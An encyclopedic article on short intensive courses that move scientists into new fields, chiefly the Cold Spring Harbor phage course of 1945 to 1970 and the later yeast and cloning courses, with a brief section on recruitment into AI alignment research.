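# Intensive Summer Courses and Schools That Brought Scientists into New Fields

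## What intensive courses for newcomers are

An intensive course for newcomers is a short program, usually residential, in which scientists from one field learn the working methods of another. Some last a week or two, others most of a summer. Biologists have run such courses since the 1940s, and physicists, neuroscientists, computer engineers and complex-systems researchers have too. More recently, several programs have offered the same kind of entry to AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend and on checking that they do. The students are rarely beginners in science, and many have a doctorate and publications, but they cannot yet do the new field's routine work, such as growing a virus on a dish of bacteria or tracing which parts of a neural network produced a given answer.

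A migrating scientist is a researcher who trained in one field and takes up research in another. The move is a field switch if it lasts and the person's main research shifts to the new field. A sabbatical in a colleague's laboratory or a single joint paper is not a field switch.

### The ordinary route into a field

Most scientists enter a field through a doctorate. A student joins a research group, works for years on a problem that the supervisor probably helped to choose, and learns the group's methods largely by watching and asking colleagues. For people who received US science or engineering doctorates in 2024, the median time to the degree was 5.6 years from the start of the doctoral program and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree, according to *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, a table from NCSES, the federal office for science statistics. The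 median time from the start of the program was similar across the fields most relevant here: 5.3 years in mathematics and statistics, 5.6 in computer science, and 5.7 in both the physical and the biological sciences.

In many fields a postdoctoral post, or postdoc, comes next. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, use the definition that two US funding agencies adopted in 2007: a temporary period of mentored, advanced training for someone who already holds a doctorate. People have long used postdocs to change fields. In a 1981 report that Ginther and Rosenbloom cite, 84% of postdocs said they had taken the post to gain research experience, to work with a particular group or to switch fields, but the figure doesn't separate the three reasons. Most postdocs are paid from a professor's research grant, and a professor who has to complete the funded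 research has a reason to prefer someone who can already do the work.

Scientific training takes longer than it used to. Cheng (2023), in *What's another year?*, reconstructed the careers of 135,599 people with US research doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Those who graduated between 1960 and 1980 had spent an average of 5.8 years in graduate school, compared with 8.0 years for the cohorts of 2000 to 2013. These means count all graduate schooling, so they are higher than the government's median for the doctoral program alone. Adding postdocs brought the average to 9.1 years of training before a first permanent job. Each year as a postdoc was associated with about $3,700 less in average annual earnings over the three decades after the doctorate. Some of that gap may exist because people who choose postdocs seem to care more about research and less about salary,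 but the postdoc years themselves are clearly low-paid. The biologist Gerald Rubin finished his postdoc in 1976 and won a faculty position at Harvard Medical School at the age of 26, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet. Postdocs now often last three times as long as his did, and people typically start them in their thirties.

A scientist who changes fields by the ordinary route repeats part of their training, on a trainee's pay, and is slightly less likely to be admitted. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at one large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject. With grades, test scores and other credentials held constant, a change of field of average size was associated with a 5.3% lower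 chance of admission, which is less than one percentage point against a base rate of 15%. Among those who enrolled, an average change of field was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time, but with no measurable difference in early publications or citations.

These penalties are modest, and they were measured at a single university among people who had little to lose yet. Someone who changes fields ten years into a career also gives up a reputation and professional contacts. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which established researchers who changed direction published less successfully and received fewer citations.

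Funding exists for a slow, full-length switch. The Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP) offers three-year fellowships to people with doctorates in subjects such as physics or mathematics who have never worked in the life sciences, provided they move to a new country. There are few places. HFSP's *Fellowships Awarded to 55 Pioneering Postdoctoral Scientists from 26 Nations* reports 55 awards from 746 applicants in 2026, and that total includes a second type of fellowship for people with a background in biology.

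The length of the ordinary route limits whole fields as well as individuals. Benjamin Orsburn, who works in proteomics, the large-scale study of the proteins in cells and tissues, wondered why his field had grown more slowly than investors expected. For *Where Do Proteomics People Come from?* (2026), he gathered the training histories of 226 researchers and found that about 69% had learned proteomics during a doctorate or postdoc and another 13% on the job. He recruited many of them through his own social media accounts, so academics are probably over-represented, as he admits. Still, a field that trains people this way cannot double its workforce in much less than the six to nine years that the training takes. Orsburn also doubts that the work requires all of that training. He suspects, half joking, that he could have cleaned a metal lens from a vacuum chamber without twelve years of university.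 Short courses rest on the same suspicion, that an experienced scientist entering a new field needs much less than a full training.

### Four formats

In a bench course, students do a field's experiments or programming exercises themselves, under instruction. The best-known example is the summer course on phages (viruses that infect bacteria) that the physicist Max Delbrück started at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1945. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), its founders meant it for physicists and biochemists as well as biologists.

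A lecture school is a short residential course taught through lectures and discussion, with little or no laboratory work. Since 1951, young physicists have gathered at Les Houches, in the French Alps, to hear researchers lecture on a subject over several weeks.

A project school puts students from different fields into teams that carry out their own small research projects. The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico runs one on complex systems, where a physicist and an ecologist may build a model together.

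In a research residency, a newcomer does original research under a mentor for several months. MATS (2026), which prepares people for work on AI alignment, lasts twelve weeks, and fellows can then apply for a further six to twelve months.

The formats overlap. Bench courses usually include lectures, and a lecture school may hold problem sessions, so the label depends on what fills most of the working day. Students practise different things in each. The instructors of a bench course generally know what result each exercise should give, so a student whose result looks wrong can find the mistake that afternoon with their help. In a residency project, nobody knows the answer in advance. The fellow practises choosing a question and abandoning a bad one, but may take weeks to discover an early mistake. Hands-on teaching also needs equipment and many instructors, which keeps classes small, whereas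 one lecturer can teach a full room.

### What a course can do for a newcomer

The obvious purpose of an intensive course is to teach a method. Maloy notes in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* that new methods often let scientists answer questions they previously could not, and people will travel to learn one. The laboratory has run courses every year since 1945. Its *About CSHL Meetings & Courses* describes the audience as practicing scientists, from graduate students to heads of laboratories, who must learn new techniques or sometimes "entire subfields". The laboratory says in *Courses & Workshops* that participants will gain knowledge that would have taken months to piece together at home. This is an advertising claim with no measurement to support it, but it is plausible, mainly because published papers leave out much of what researchers do. Part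 of what they omit is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people use but have not fully put into words, or cannot.

A course can also help a person decide whether to switch fields. Someone who discovers in the second week that the daily work is tedious has lost far less time than a doctoral student who discovers it in the third year. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing on a careers page of the effective altruism movement (which urges people to choose work by how much good it does), places the residency under "Testing your fit for a certain career path", among other headings. This purpose makes successes harder to count, because a student who tries a field, dislikes it and returns to the old one may have made excellent use of the summer but will still appear in the alumni figures as a failure.

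Intensive courses also introduce newcomers to people who may later help them enter the field. The instructors often run laboratories or sit on hiring committees, and they see a student work for days, which an interview doesn't allow. Such a contact may help with admissions. In the doctoral applications that Xiang and colleagues studied, the admissions penalty for changing fields was about three quarters smaller when the applicant had a letter of recommendation from someone who published in the new field. This estimate is uncertain because it was statistically significant on two of the study's measures of distance between fields but not on the main one. The letter may also be a sign that the applicant had already done some work in the field. Still, a course taught by a field's leading researchers is one of the few ways a newcomer can get such a letter.

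A course may serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A lecture school may introduce a physicist to the leading people in a subject without teaching any techniques. Many people who take a bench course have no plans to leave their own field and want to learn a method they can use on the problems they already work on.

### AI alignment and the people it recruits

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds alignment research, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the aim as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. This is difficult partly because developers make a modern AI model by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its output scores well on some measure, rather than by writing out its behavior line by line, and a high score can fail to reflect what they intended.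 Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a program that recommends content and is supposed to benefit its users. If its makers measure benefit by time spent on the platform, material that leaves users angry or addicted can score very well.

Several older sciences have tools that seem to bear on this. Levine, a mathematician trying to recruit other mathematicians, argues that words such as "goal" and "belief" need definitions exact enough to let someone measure goals and beliefs in a machine. Physicists have long studied systems with vast numbers of interacting parts, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes using renormalisation, their technique for working out which small-scale details still matter at larger scales. Neuroscientists often infer what a network of cells is doing from partial recordings. Fortune (2025) compared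 a tool that the AI company Anthropic built for following a language model's internal steps to the fMRI scans neuroscientists use on human brains. Semafor reports that AI companies are hiring more neuroscientists, but largely to gain an edge over competitors. The field also needs software engineers because the experiments run as code, often on large, complicated systems. The training organization BlueDot asked hiring managers at more than ten AI safety organizations what they needed, and the engineering profile in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* calls for the technical depth to make good design decisions about databases and machine-learning pipelines. The number of newcomers is already large for such a young field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, in 2026 alone.

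### Four questions for every course

Courses as different as a phage laboratory and an alignment residency are hard to compare by reputation, and the surviving accounts of them range from careful histories to brochures. Four questions help to compare such courses.

- Who came? The answer includes their old fields, how far along they were in their careers, and how the organizers chose them.
- What did they do each day? Titles such as "workshop" and "institute" reveal very little, and a timetable usually settles which format a course really had.
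- What did they take home? It might be a technique, a strain of bacteria, working code or a set of notes, or just the name of someone who would answer a letter.
- What did they do afterwards? Some switched fields, some carried a method back to their old one, and some did nothing further with it.

It is easy to give a course too much credit for what its alumni achieve. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory counts nine Nobel laureates among the scientists its courses have trained. Part of any such record is a selection effect, which comes from who applied and who got in. Whatever the course itself caused is the training effect. Separating the two requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the course and can't be observed directly. The problem is probably worst where admission is hardest. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that many AI safety fellowships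 accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and people who are admitted at that rate might well have entered the field without help.

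## The Cold Spring Harbor phage course, 1945 to 1970

The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor ran every summer for 26 years and has a reputation for turning physicists into biologists. Its early years are unusually easy to check because the laboratory printed the first course's program and the names of everyone who enrolled in the first five courses.

### Why a physicist chose a virus

A bacteriophage, or phage, attaches to a bacterium, multiplies inside it and then usually bursts it, a process called lysis. The microbiologist Félix d'Hérelle came across phages in 1915 while investigating dysentery among soldiers near Paris. Samples from the patients destroyed his bacterial cultures, even after he had filtered the bacteria out of the samples, according to *The Forgotten History of Bacteriophages in Bulgaria*. Doctors soon tried phages as a treatment for dysentery and cholera. The results were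 ambiguous, and interest faded once better drugs arrived, as *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages* recounts.

Max Delbrück took his doctorate in theoretical physics at Göttingen in 1930. In Copenhagen, he became interested in Niels Bohr's speculation that ideas from quantum mechanics might apply to biology, according to *Delbruck*, a profile in the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) magazine Engineering and Science. He moved home to Berlin in 1932, largely because he hoped to learn biology from the research institutes there. From 1934 he and a small group of physicists and biologists met privately, mostly in his mother's house. In 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation supported his move to Caltech, which had attracted him because of its fruit-fly geneticists. He learned about phages there in a chance conversation, according to *Deep Reads*, a guide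 to books on the history of molecular genetics. He was soon measuring their growth with a colleague, Emory Ellis.

Delbrück wanted to know how living things reproduce, and phages do it quickly and in numbers that an experimenter can count. One particle infects a bacterium and about 200 come out half an hour later, according to *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Delbrück. A fruit fly has to grow from an egg into an adult before it can breed, and most of that development has nothing to do with how a gene copies itself. Delbrück also hoped that biology would turn up a paradox as deep as the one that had led physicists to quantum mechanics. It never did, and conventional processes explained molecular genetics. Phages were still a sound choice of organism. The geneticist Hermann Muller had already predicted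 in the early 1920s that bacteria and their phages would reveal more about the hereditary material than his own fruit flies, according to Haber's *101 years ago* (2023).

Delbrück took most of a decade to move from physics to biology, with no course to help him. When his fellowship ran out, he accepted a junior post teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that half his time be kept free for biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993).

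At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy who was studying phages in New York. Their best-known experiment helps to explain why Delbrück later wanted students who could do mathematics. When a phage attacks a culture of bacteria, most cells die, but a few survive and pass on their resistance. Either contact with the phage had made those cells resistant, or they were already mutants when it arrived. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few cells, and then exposing all of them to phage. The average number of survivors could not distinguish between the two explanations, but the variation between cultures could. If contact caused the resistance, every culture should contain about the same number of survivors, apart from sampling error. If mutations happened at random while the cultures grew, an early mutation would leave many resistant descendants,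 and the numbers would vary widely from culture to culture. Delbrück worked out the mathematics within two weeks. The numbers did vary widely, and their 1943 paper provided the first real evidence that bacteria inherit traits through genes.

### The phage treaty

Until 1944 most phage researchers worked with phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories reported different results, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or they had studied different viruses. Delbrück therefore negotiated what phage workers called the "phage treaty", an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, labeled T1 to T7, and on one host that all seven infect, strain B of the common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

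The treaty gave the field a model system, a standard organism that researchers agree to study so that they can compare results. It also allowed laboratories to use tools developed elsewhere. In the summer of 1945 Joseph Reynolds, one of Delbrück's assistants, bred a strain of *E. coli* through a series of mutations until it resisted all seven phages. Just before the last step, the bacteria resisted every phage except T6. Anyone with an unlabeled T phage could add it to those bacteria, and if they died, the phage was T6. Such a strain would have been of little use to a laboratory that studied its own collection of viruses. Later researchers built much larger sets of mutants, mainly of T4, and shared them freely, according to *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*.

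The agreement meant that newcomers had much less to learn. In three weeks, students could not survey all the viruses of bacteria, but they could become competent with a few standard ones, then go home and check their numbers against other people's.

### The first course, day by day

Delbrück taught the first course from July 23 to August 11, 1945, with Reynolds and A. H. Doermann as assistants. The Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945) includes the program and explains that the course was held because phages had aroused some interest among biologists, but very few people knew the techniques. The laboratory mailed an outline to people who might be interested and told them to plan no other work for the three weeks. Students had to take an admission test on the mathematics they would need, which was multiplying and dividing large numbers, some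 calculus, and the properties of exponential functions.

Six people enrolled. Martha Baylor and Phyllis Margaretten came from the chemistry department of the University of Illinois. Rollin Hotchkiss and Herman Kalckar worked at medical research institutes in New York, and Stuart Mudd was a professor of bacteriology at the University of Pennsylvania. Thorbjörn Sigurgeirsson was an Icelander on a Rockefeller fellowship, and his subject does not appear on the class list.

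Students did lab experiments for half a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and spent half a day on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays working through the results together. The schedule suited the work because bacteria plated one day would have grown enough to examine the next.

In the first of the nine laboratory periods, students were to add a little phage to a growing culture and watch the bacteria burst in large numbers, after which resistant survivors would begin to grow. They also learned to measure the concentration of a phage stock, picked out colonies of resistant bacteria, and isolated a new phage from feces. In the second period, they used a microscope to watch bacteria burst. In the third, they used antisera, blood serum containing antibodies against particular phages, to sort phages into groups and to measure how fast each serum inactivated them. In the fourth, they tested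 the resistant bacteria from the first period against several phages to find out which kinds of resistance occurred together, and looked for mutant phages that could infect a wider range of bacteria.

The class spent three of the remaining five periods on the one-step growth experiment, a method from Delbrück's years at Caltech. The experimenter mixes phages with bacteria, allows a few minutes for them to attach, and dilutes the mixture so heavily that newly released phages will rarely reach another cell. The experimenter then puts samples on plates of bacteria at regular intervals. At first the count of infected spots stays level, because an infected cell makes a single spot however many phages are growing inside it. When the cells burst, every released phage makes its own spot and the count climbs to a second plateau. The length of the first plateau gives the latent period, the time a phage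 needs to multiply inside the cell. Dividing the count at the second plateau by the count at the first gives the average number of phages released per infected cell. The class did a rough version in the fifth period, a precise one in the seventh, and one with several phages per cell in the eighth.

In the sixth period, the students learned to plate phages on a mixture of two bacterial strains, each resistant to a different phage. A phage that kills only one of the strains leaves a cloudy spot, whereas a cell that releases both phages leaves a clear one. This prepared them for the final experiment in the ninth period, within three weeks of growing their first stock of phage. They infected bacteria with two kinds of phage at once to observe mutual exclusion, in which one kind multiplies and the other doesn't. Delbrück, their teacher, had discovered this rule and was still investigating it.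 That same summer, he began studying an unexpected exception, in which the rule seemed to fail for closely related phages.

Several participants stayed on for small research projects. Margaretten studied a newly isolated phage that turned out to need special growing conditions. Baylor, Sigurgeirsson and Reynolds tested a compact electron microscope on loan from the Radio Corporation of America. At most 5% of their pictures were usable, and they concluded that the machine was unsuitable for phage research.

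### Two calculations

The admission test looks less eccentric beside the arithmetic that the students had to do every day. A phage stock can hold billions of particles per milliliter, far too many to count, so the experimenter dilutes it. Mixing one milliliter of stock into 99 milliliters of liquid dilutes it a hundredfold, and doing this three times in a row dilutes it a millionfold. The experimenter then puts 0.1 milliliter of the final mixture on a plate covered with bacteria. Each phage infects a cell, its descendants infect the neighbors, and a visible clear spot appears, called a plaque. If there are 150 plaques, the concentration of the original stock was

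150 ÷ (0.1 × 0.000001) = 1,500,000,000 phages per milliliter.

The random error in such a count is roughly its square root, here about 12 plaques, or 8%. Diluting the sample ten times more would leave about 15 plaques and an error of around 25%, while diluting it ten times less would give some 1,500 plaques, which would start to run together. The calculation also assumes that every phage makes a plaque. Some do not, so the fourth period included work on the efficiency of plating.

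The other calculation determines how many phages to add to the bacteria. To measure what a single phage produces, the experimenter wants each infected cell to have received exactly one. But phages hit cells at random, so equal numbers of phages and cells will leave some cells with none and others with two or three. If there are *m* phages per cell on average, the Poisson distribution gives the proportion of cells that receive exactly *k* of them:

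P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

If an experimenter adds one phage for every ten cells (*m* = 0.1), 90.5% of the cells receive no phage, 9.05% receive one, and 0.47% receive two or more. About 95% of the infected cells therefore carry a single phage, compared with 58% when there is an average of one phage per cell. The experimenter leaves nine out of ten cells uninfected to get a clean measurement. Mixed infections require a high ratio of phages to cells. At five phages per cell, a ratio that researchers at the laboratory used in 1947, fewer than 1% of cells escape infection.

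Doermann was studying phages that usually destroyed bacteria in 21 to 25 minutes but took almost eight hours when there were more of them. A student who added too much phage could ruin an experiment by timing a different process.

### Who took the course

The second class, in 1946, had twelve students, who had to work in pairs to save materials. The instructors found that this helped everyone, because several students were highly qualified bacteriologists and taught their partners. The work was much better than in 1945, and the course had time for more advanced experiments, according to the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1946). One of the twelve, the New York University bacteriologist Mark Adams, shared the teaching with Delbrück the following summer and ran the course himself in 1948 and 1949.

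The annual reports also allow a count of the physicists, although the lists often give a student's employer rather than subject. The 1947 counts come from the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1947), and the 1948 and 1949 counts come from the reports of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

| Year | Students | Students identifiable as physicists |
|---|---|---|
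| 1945 | 6 | None, with one student's subject not given |
| 1946 | 12 | None |
| 1947 | 15 | Three, and probably a fourth |
| 1948 | 14 | One |
| 1949 | 14 | Unknown, since the list gives no departments |

The three physicists in the 1947 course were Leo Szilard, Aaron Novick and P. Morrison of Cornell University's physics department. The probable fourth was Richard Roberts of the Carnegie Institution's Department of Terrestrial Magnetism. The physicist in the 1948 course was Seymour Benzer of Purdue University.

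Four or five of the 47 people who took the first four courses were physicists, and another four came from chemistry departments. The known total from the physical sciences was therefore nine at most, or fewer than one in five. The true number may be somewhat higher because the lists have gaps, but the typical student was a biochemist, a bacteriologist or a geneticist. Thirty of the 47 had doctorates and were active researchers, and most of the others were graduate students.

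By contrast, the National Academy of Sciences' *Return to Caltech* (1993), another chapter of the Delbrück memoir, reports that up to 1953 about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from the biological sciences. Both counts could be right, since many of the biologists who took the course may have gone back to their own subjects with a new technique, and physicists could enter the field without taking it.

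### The physicists before and after

Szilard was one of the first physicists to see how a nuclear chain reaction might work, and he is the most famous scientist on the early class lists who changed fields. The 1947 list already gives his title as Professor of Biophysics at the University of Chicago, so he had committed himself to biology, at least formally, before he arrived. He still lacked a way to do experiments in it.

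Novick came from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It is less clear when he decided to leave physics, but he took the same course as Szilard and they began research together as soon as it ended, which suggests that they had planned to work together. They infected bacteria with two phages, T2 and a mutant form of T4, to see whether the offspring would exchange a trait. Some offspring showed new combinations. They also wanted to know whether one phage lost the trait when the other gained it, but their preliminary results could not settle that. Mixed infection had been the last exercise in the 1945 program, so within weeks they were applying the course's methods to a question of their own.

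By 1949 Szilard and Novick's laboratory in Chicago was sending students to Cold Spring Harbor, including eighteen-year-old Gordon Lark. In an oral history, Lark (2015) recalled Szilard telling him that he did not need a job and should spend the summer taking either the phage course or a bacteriology course in California. He also recalled that he could not afford the tuition, so Adams hired him to wash dishes. By late August he and Adams were lecturing on a mutant of phage T5 that they had named Malarky. In a dilute salt solution, it was about 1,000 times more resistant to heat than the original strain, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

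Benzer's case is harder to interpret. He clearly switched fields: he was in Purdue's physics department when he took the course in 1948, and in the mid-1950s he was studying the fine structure of two genes in phage T4. His enrollment shows that he was already interested in phages, but not whether he came to test an idea or had already decided to leave physics.

Physicists of that period often had a reason to be curious about genes before they heard of the course. In *What Is Life?*, a short book of the 1940s, the quantum physicist Erwin Schrödinger restated part of a paper on mutation that Delbrück had written with two colleagues in Berlin. According to *Engineering and Science*, most biologists took little notice, but several excellent physicists read the book and later moved into phage research. It does not mention phages, so they could hardly have learned from it how to begin. The course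 could give them a specific organism and a set of methods.

Gunther Stent, a chemist in Benzer's class, also turned a course exercise into research. The 1948 course included a new experiment on how quickly antibodies inactivate phages. Stent stayed for the rest of the summer to study that reaction and found that it slowed once few active phages remained. He assumed that each surviving phage becomes harder to inactivate the longer it is exposed, and the equation he derived from this assumption fitted his measurements for T3 and T5. By the time the annual report came out, his address was Caltech.

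### Where the students ended up

Well over 400 students, many from abroad, took the 26 courses between 1945 and 1970. The best figure for their later careers covers the first ten courses. According to the National Academy of Sciences, at least 30 of those courses' about 130 students, nearly one in four, became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists.

The memoir does not define "recognized" and offers no comparison group, so it is unknown how many students would have become recognized without the course. Some were hardly newcomers, including Vernon Bryson and Albert Kelner from the classes of 1946 and 1947, who were already working on mutations in microorganisms at the host laboratory. The memoir concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed the interest of those who went on. The remaining hundred or so students were not necessarily failures, since the organizers'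 stated aims were to teach new methods and stimulate interest in phage research.

Engineering and Science makes a much stronger claim, that the course became essential for anyone who wanted to count as a phage biologist. The class lists contradict this, at least for the early years. James Watson, who later worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, spent the summer of 1948 at Cold Spring Harbor doing phage research, but he was there as Luria's graduate student and is on none of the lists from 1945 to 1949. Jean Weigle, the head of the physics institute at the University of Geneva, is not on them either. He learned phage work in Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech. André Lwoff of the Pasteur Institute in Paris met the phage researchers at a Cold Spring Harbor symposium in 1946 and began studying phages about three years later without having taken the course.

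Students also took the methods home to people who had not attended. Maloy points out that published laboratory manuals with detailed protocols increased the influence of the phage course and related bacterial genetics courses. Johnston writes in *Celebrating 60 years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* that the course had a modern successor, Advanced Bacterial Genetics, by the mid-1970s.

### What kept them in the field

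Three weeks of training would probably have faded if the students had gone home to departments where nobody else worked on phages. The simplest way to prevent this was to stay for the summer. Research continued in the same building after the course, and established phage researchers came back nearly every year. During the 1948 course, visitors and resident scientists gave ten seminars, including one by Luria on reviving phages damaged by ultraviolet light and another by Renato Dulbecco on statistical methods. New students therefore met the field's leading researchers during their training.

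Delbrück also organized regular phage meetings. Eight people came to the first, in Nashville in 1947. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and were held there every year through 1981, with hundreds of participants. The laboratory's annual symposium served a similar purpose for a wider group. Its subject in 1953 was viruses, and 272 scientists crowded into the new lecture hall, many of them to discuss phages (Cobb, 2013). According to a recollection in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *CSHL AR 1969* (1969), the symposium was in effect the professional meeting of molecular biologists, who had no society of their own. They saw their friends there and heard unpublished results. Those who missed it could go to the phage meeting instead, or lecture to the students before the phage course.

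Newcomers also needed jobs. Delbrück accepted a professorship of biology at Caltech in December 1946, and his laboratory there became the place where recruits could do phage research all year. Stent was one of the first to arrive, and Benzer worked there later. Neville Symonds came from postdoctoral work on wave mechanics with Schrödinger in Dublin. The Delbrücks stayed in California in the summer of 1949 because they were expecting a child. Many of the group joined them there and held seminars several times a week.

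Delbrück sometimes took colleagues to Caltech's marine station, locked them up with paper and pencils, and told them to write up their experiments. They criticized one another's drafts while his wife, Manny, typed, and after three days each of them had a finished paper. For a scientist who had not yet published in the new field, this may have helped as much as learning another technique. It also makes it hard to credit the course alone, because the people who stayed in phage research often had the summers, the meetings and a post at Caltech as well.

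### The participants as historians

Much of this story comes from people who took part in it. Delbrück's colleagues wrote a volume of essays for his sixtieth birthday in 1966, and the Academy's memoir relies heavily on the recollections of Luria, Watson and other friends. Watson was the director of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory when he described the summer of 1948 as close to perfect. The laboratory has also collected oral history interviews with more than 80 leading scientists. Pollock (2004) writes in *Talking Science*, an article about that collection, that the phage course trained many of the leaders of molecular genetics. Scientists who became famous in a field have good reason to remember their introduction to it warmly, and students who lost interest in phages and returned to their earlier fields were unlikely to contribute essays.

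This objection only partly applies to the annual reports, because the laboratory compiled them soon after each summer, when nobody could know which students would become famous. Their records of dates, experiments and names do not rely on memory. They include disappointments such as the unusable microscope and Szilard and Novick's inconclusive crosses. They can also be used to correct some later accounts, for example on Szilard's title and the small number of physicists.

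The laboratory's reports are weaker evidence of how good the course was. The laboratory wrote them for its members, whose contributions it partly depended on, and the director, Milislav Demerec, called the first course "very successful" before its six students had had time to do much with what they had learned. The reports also contain almost nothing about what the students were planning when they arrived, or whether the three-week course changed those plans, so historians have to rely on what the students said later.

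## Yeast genetics and gene cloning courses at Cold Spring Harbor

The phage course ran for the twenty-fourth time in the summer of 1968, when James Watson was the new director of the laboratory where he had once worked as a graduate student. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1968* (1968), he asked whether the summer courses were "still worthwhile" or ought to become more adventurous. He kept the phage and bacterial genetics courses because he saw no decline in the students or in the problems they worked on. But he thought biologists might soon solve some important problems about animal cells, such as how a virus makes a normal cell cancerous, so he split the laboratory's single course on animal cells into three for 1969. These covered growing the cells, the viruses that infect them, and the viruses that cause tumors.

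Much of the old animal-cell course, which Philip Marcus and Gordon Sato taught to 14 students in August 1968, resembled phage work. The students counted viruses by their plaques, measured how antibodies inactivated them, and plotted a one-step growth curve, as Delbrück's first students had done with phages in 1945. Growing the host cells was harder than growing bacteria, which multiply overnight in broth, because the students had to prepare cultures from chick and mouse embryos and test them for contaminating microbes.

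Delbrück had moved on by then, and that summer he helped teach a course on how organisms sense their surroundings, with experiments on bacteria, a fungus, silkworm moths and mussels. Four of its 15 students gave physics as their subject, a larger share than in the early phage classes.

By 1970 all the animal-cell courses had far more good applicants than places. Some students already worked on animal cells, and others were deciding whether to start. Watson wrote in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1970* (1970) that he expected many of the undecided to start, but that a few had concluded that animal cells were not at all like bacteria and that they should back out. He gave no numbers for either group.

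### The yeast course

Gerald Fink of Cornell University and Fred Sherman of the University of Rochester started the yeast genetics course in 1970. That year it ran from June 14 to July 4 and had ten students, and Bruce Lukins of Rochester also taught. Yeast is a single-celled fungus that keeps its DNA in a nucleus, as animal cells do, but forms colonies on a dish, as bacteria do. A bacterial geneticist could therefore keep plating cells, selecting mutants and counting colonies while studying an organism much more closely related to animals.

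Unlike bacteria and phages, yeast also goes through meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm in animals. The course taught students to use meiosis in tetrad analysis. The experimenter mixes two strains of opposite mating type, and their cells fuse in pairs. When starved, a fused cell goes through meiosis and packs the four products into a small sac as spores. The experimenter weakens the wall of the sac with an enzyme, separates the spores with a fine needle under a microscope, and sets them in a row on a dish. Each spore grows into a colony, which the experimenter tests for the traits of the two parents.

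If the parents differ in one gene on a chromosome, two of the four colonies should have one version and two the other. If all four have the same version, the gene is probably outside the nucleus, for example in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The students isolated mutants of both kinds and compared them.

Tetrads also show how far apart two genes are. Suppose one parent is AB and the other ab. Some sacs contain only the parental combinations, AB and ab (call their number *P*), some contain only the new combinations, Ab and aB (*N*), and some contain one spore of each type (*T*). If the genes are on different chromosomes, *P* and *N* should be about equal. If they are close together on the same chromosome, *N* is small, because a sac of that kind requires two exchanges between the chromosomes. A standard formula gives the distance in map units:

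distance = 100 × (T + 6N) ÷ 2(P + N + T)

With 70 parental sacs, 2 nonparental and 28 mixed, the genes are 100 × (28 + 6 × 2) ÷ 200 = 20 units apart. The factor of six corrects for double exchanges, most of which look like a single exchange or none. The students used X-rays to map mutations within a single gene.

Nine of the ten students already had a doctorate or a medical degree. At least one, Gottfried Schatz of Cornell, already worked on yeast and gave one of the course's seminars on his research. The class list does not include the organisms the others had studied, so it is unclear how many phage or bacterial geneticists used the course to switch to yeast. Watson reported that all ten left highly enthusiastic about yeast's future in molecular biology, but their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what they worked on afterward.

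The laboratory documented one such change much better in a neighboring course. In 1974 Birgit Zipser took John Nicholls's new summer course on the nervous system of the leech. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *1980 Annual Report* (1980), she soon made the leech her main research animal and brought it with her when she joined the laboratory's staff about four years later. By 1980 she and a colleague, Ron McKay, had produced some 40 antibodies that each attached to particular leech nerve cells, which helped researchers tell apart cells that look alike. The dates are clear, although Watson was describing a colleague whose success reflected well on his own program.

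Fink and Sherman taught the yeast course for ten years. In the summer of 1980 they taught a parallel course in Brazil, and Brian Cox and Cal McLaughlin replaced them at Cold Spring Harbor. Fink and Sherman agreed to return the next year.

### Cloning replaces tumor viruses

The tumor-virus teaching that Watson introduced in 1969 lasted just over a decade. By the end of the 1970s he had noticed that interest was falling because most major universities now taught the material well. In 1980 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory replaced its animal virus course with one on molecular cloning, which means isolating a single gene and copying it in bacteria. Before it began, the new course had received 172 applications for 16 places, making it the laboratory's most popular ever.

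*Recipes for recombining DNA* (2020), Angela Creager's history of the manual that grew out of this course, explains the sudden demand. Until 1978 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required scientists to clone the genes of higher organisms in special containment laboratories, which few universities had. When an NIH group cloned the first complete mammalian gene in 1977, two researchers in protective gear had to pick out tens of thousands of candidates. After the NIH relaxed its rules, biologists could do most of this work in ordinary laboratories, but few knew how.

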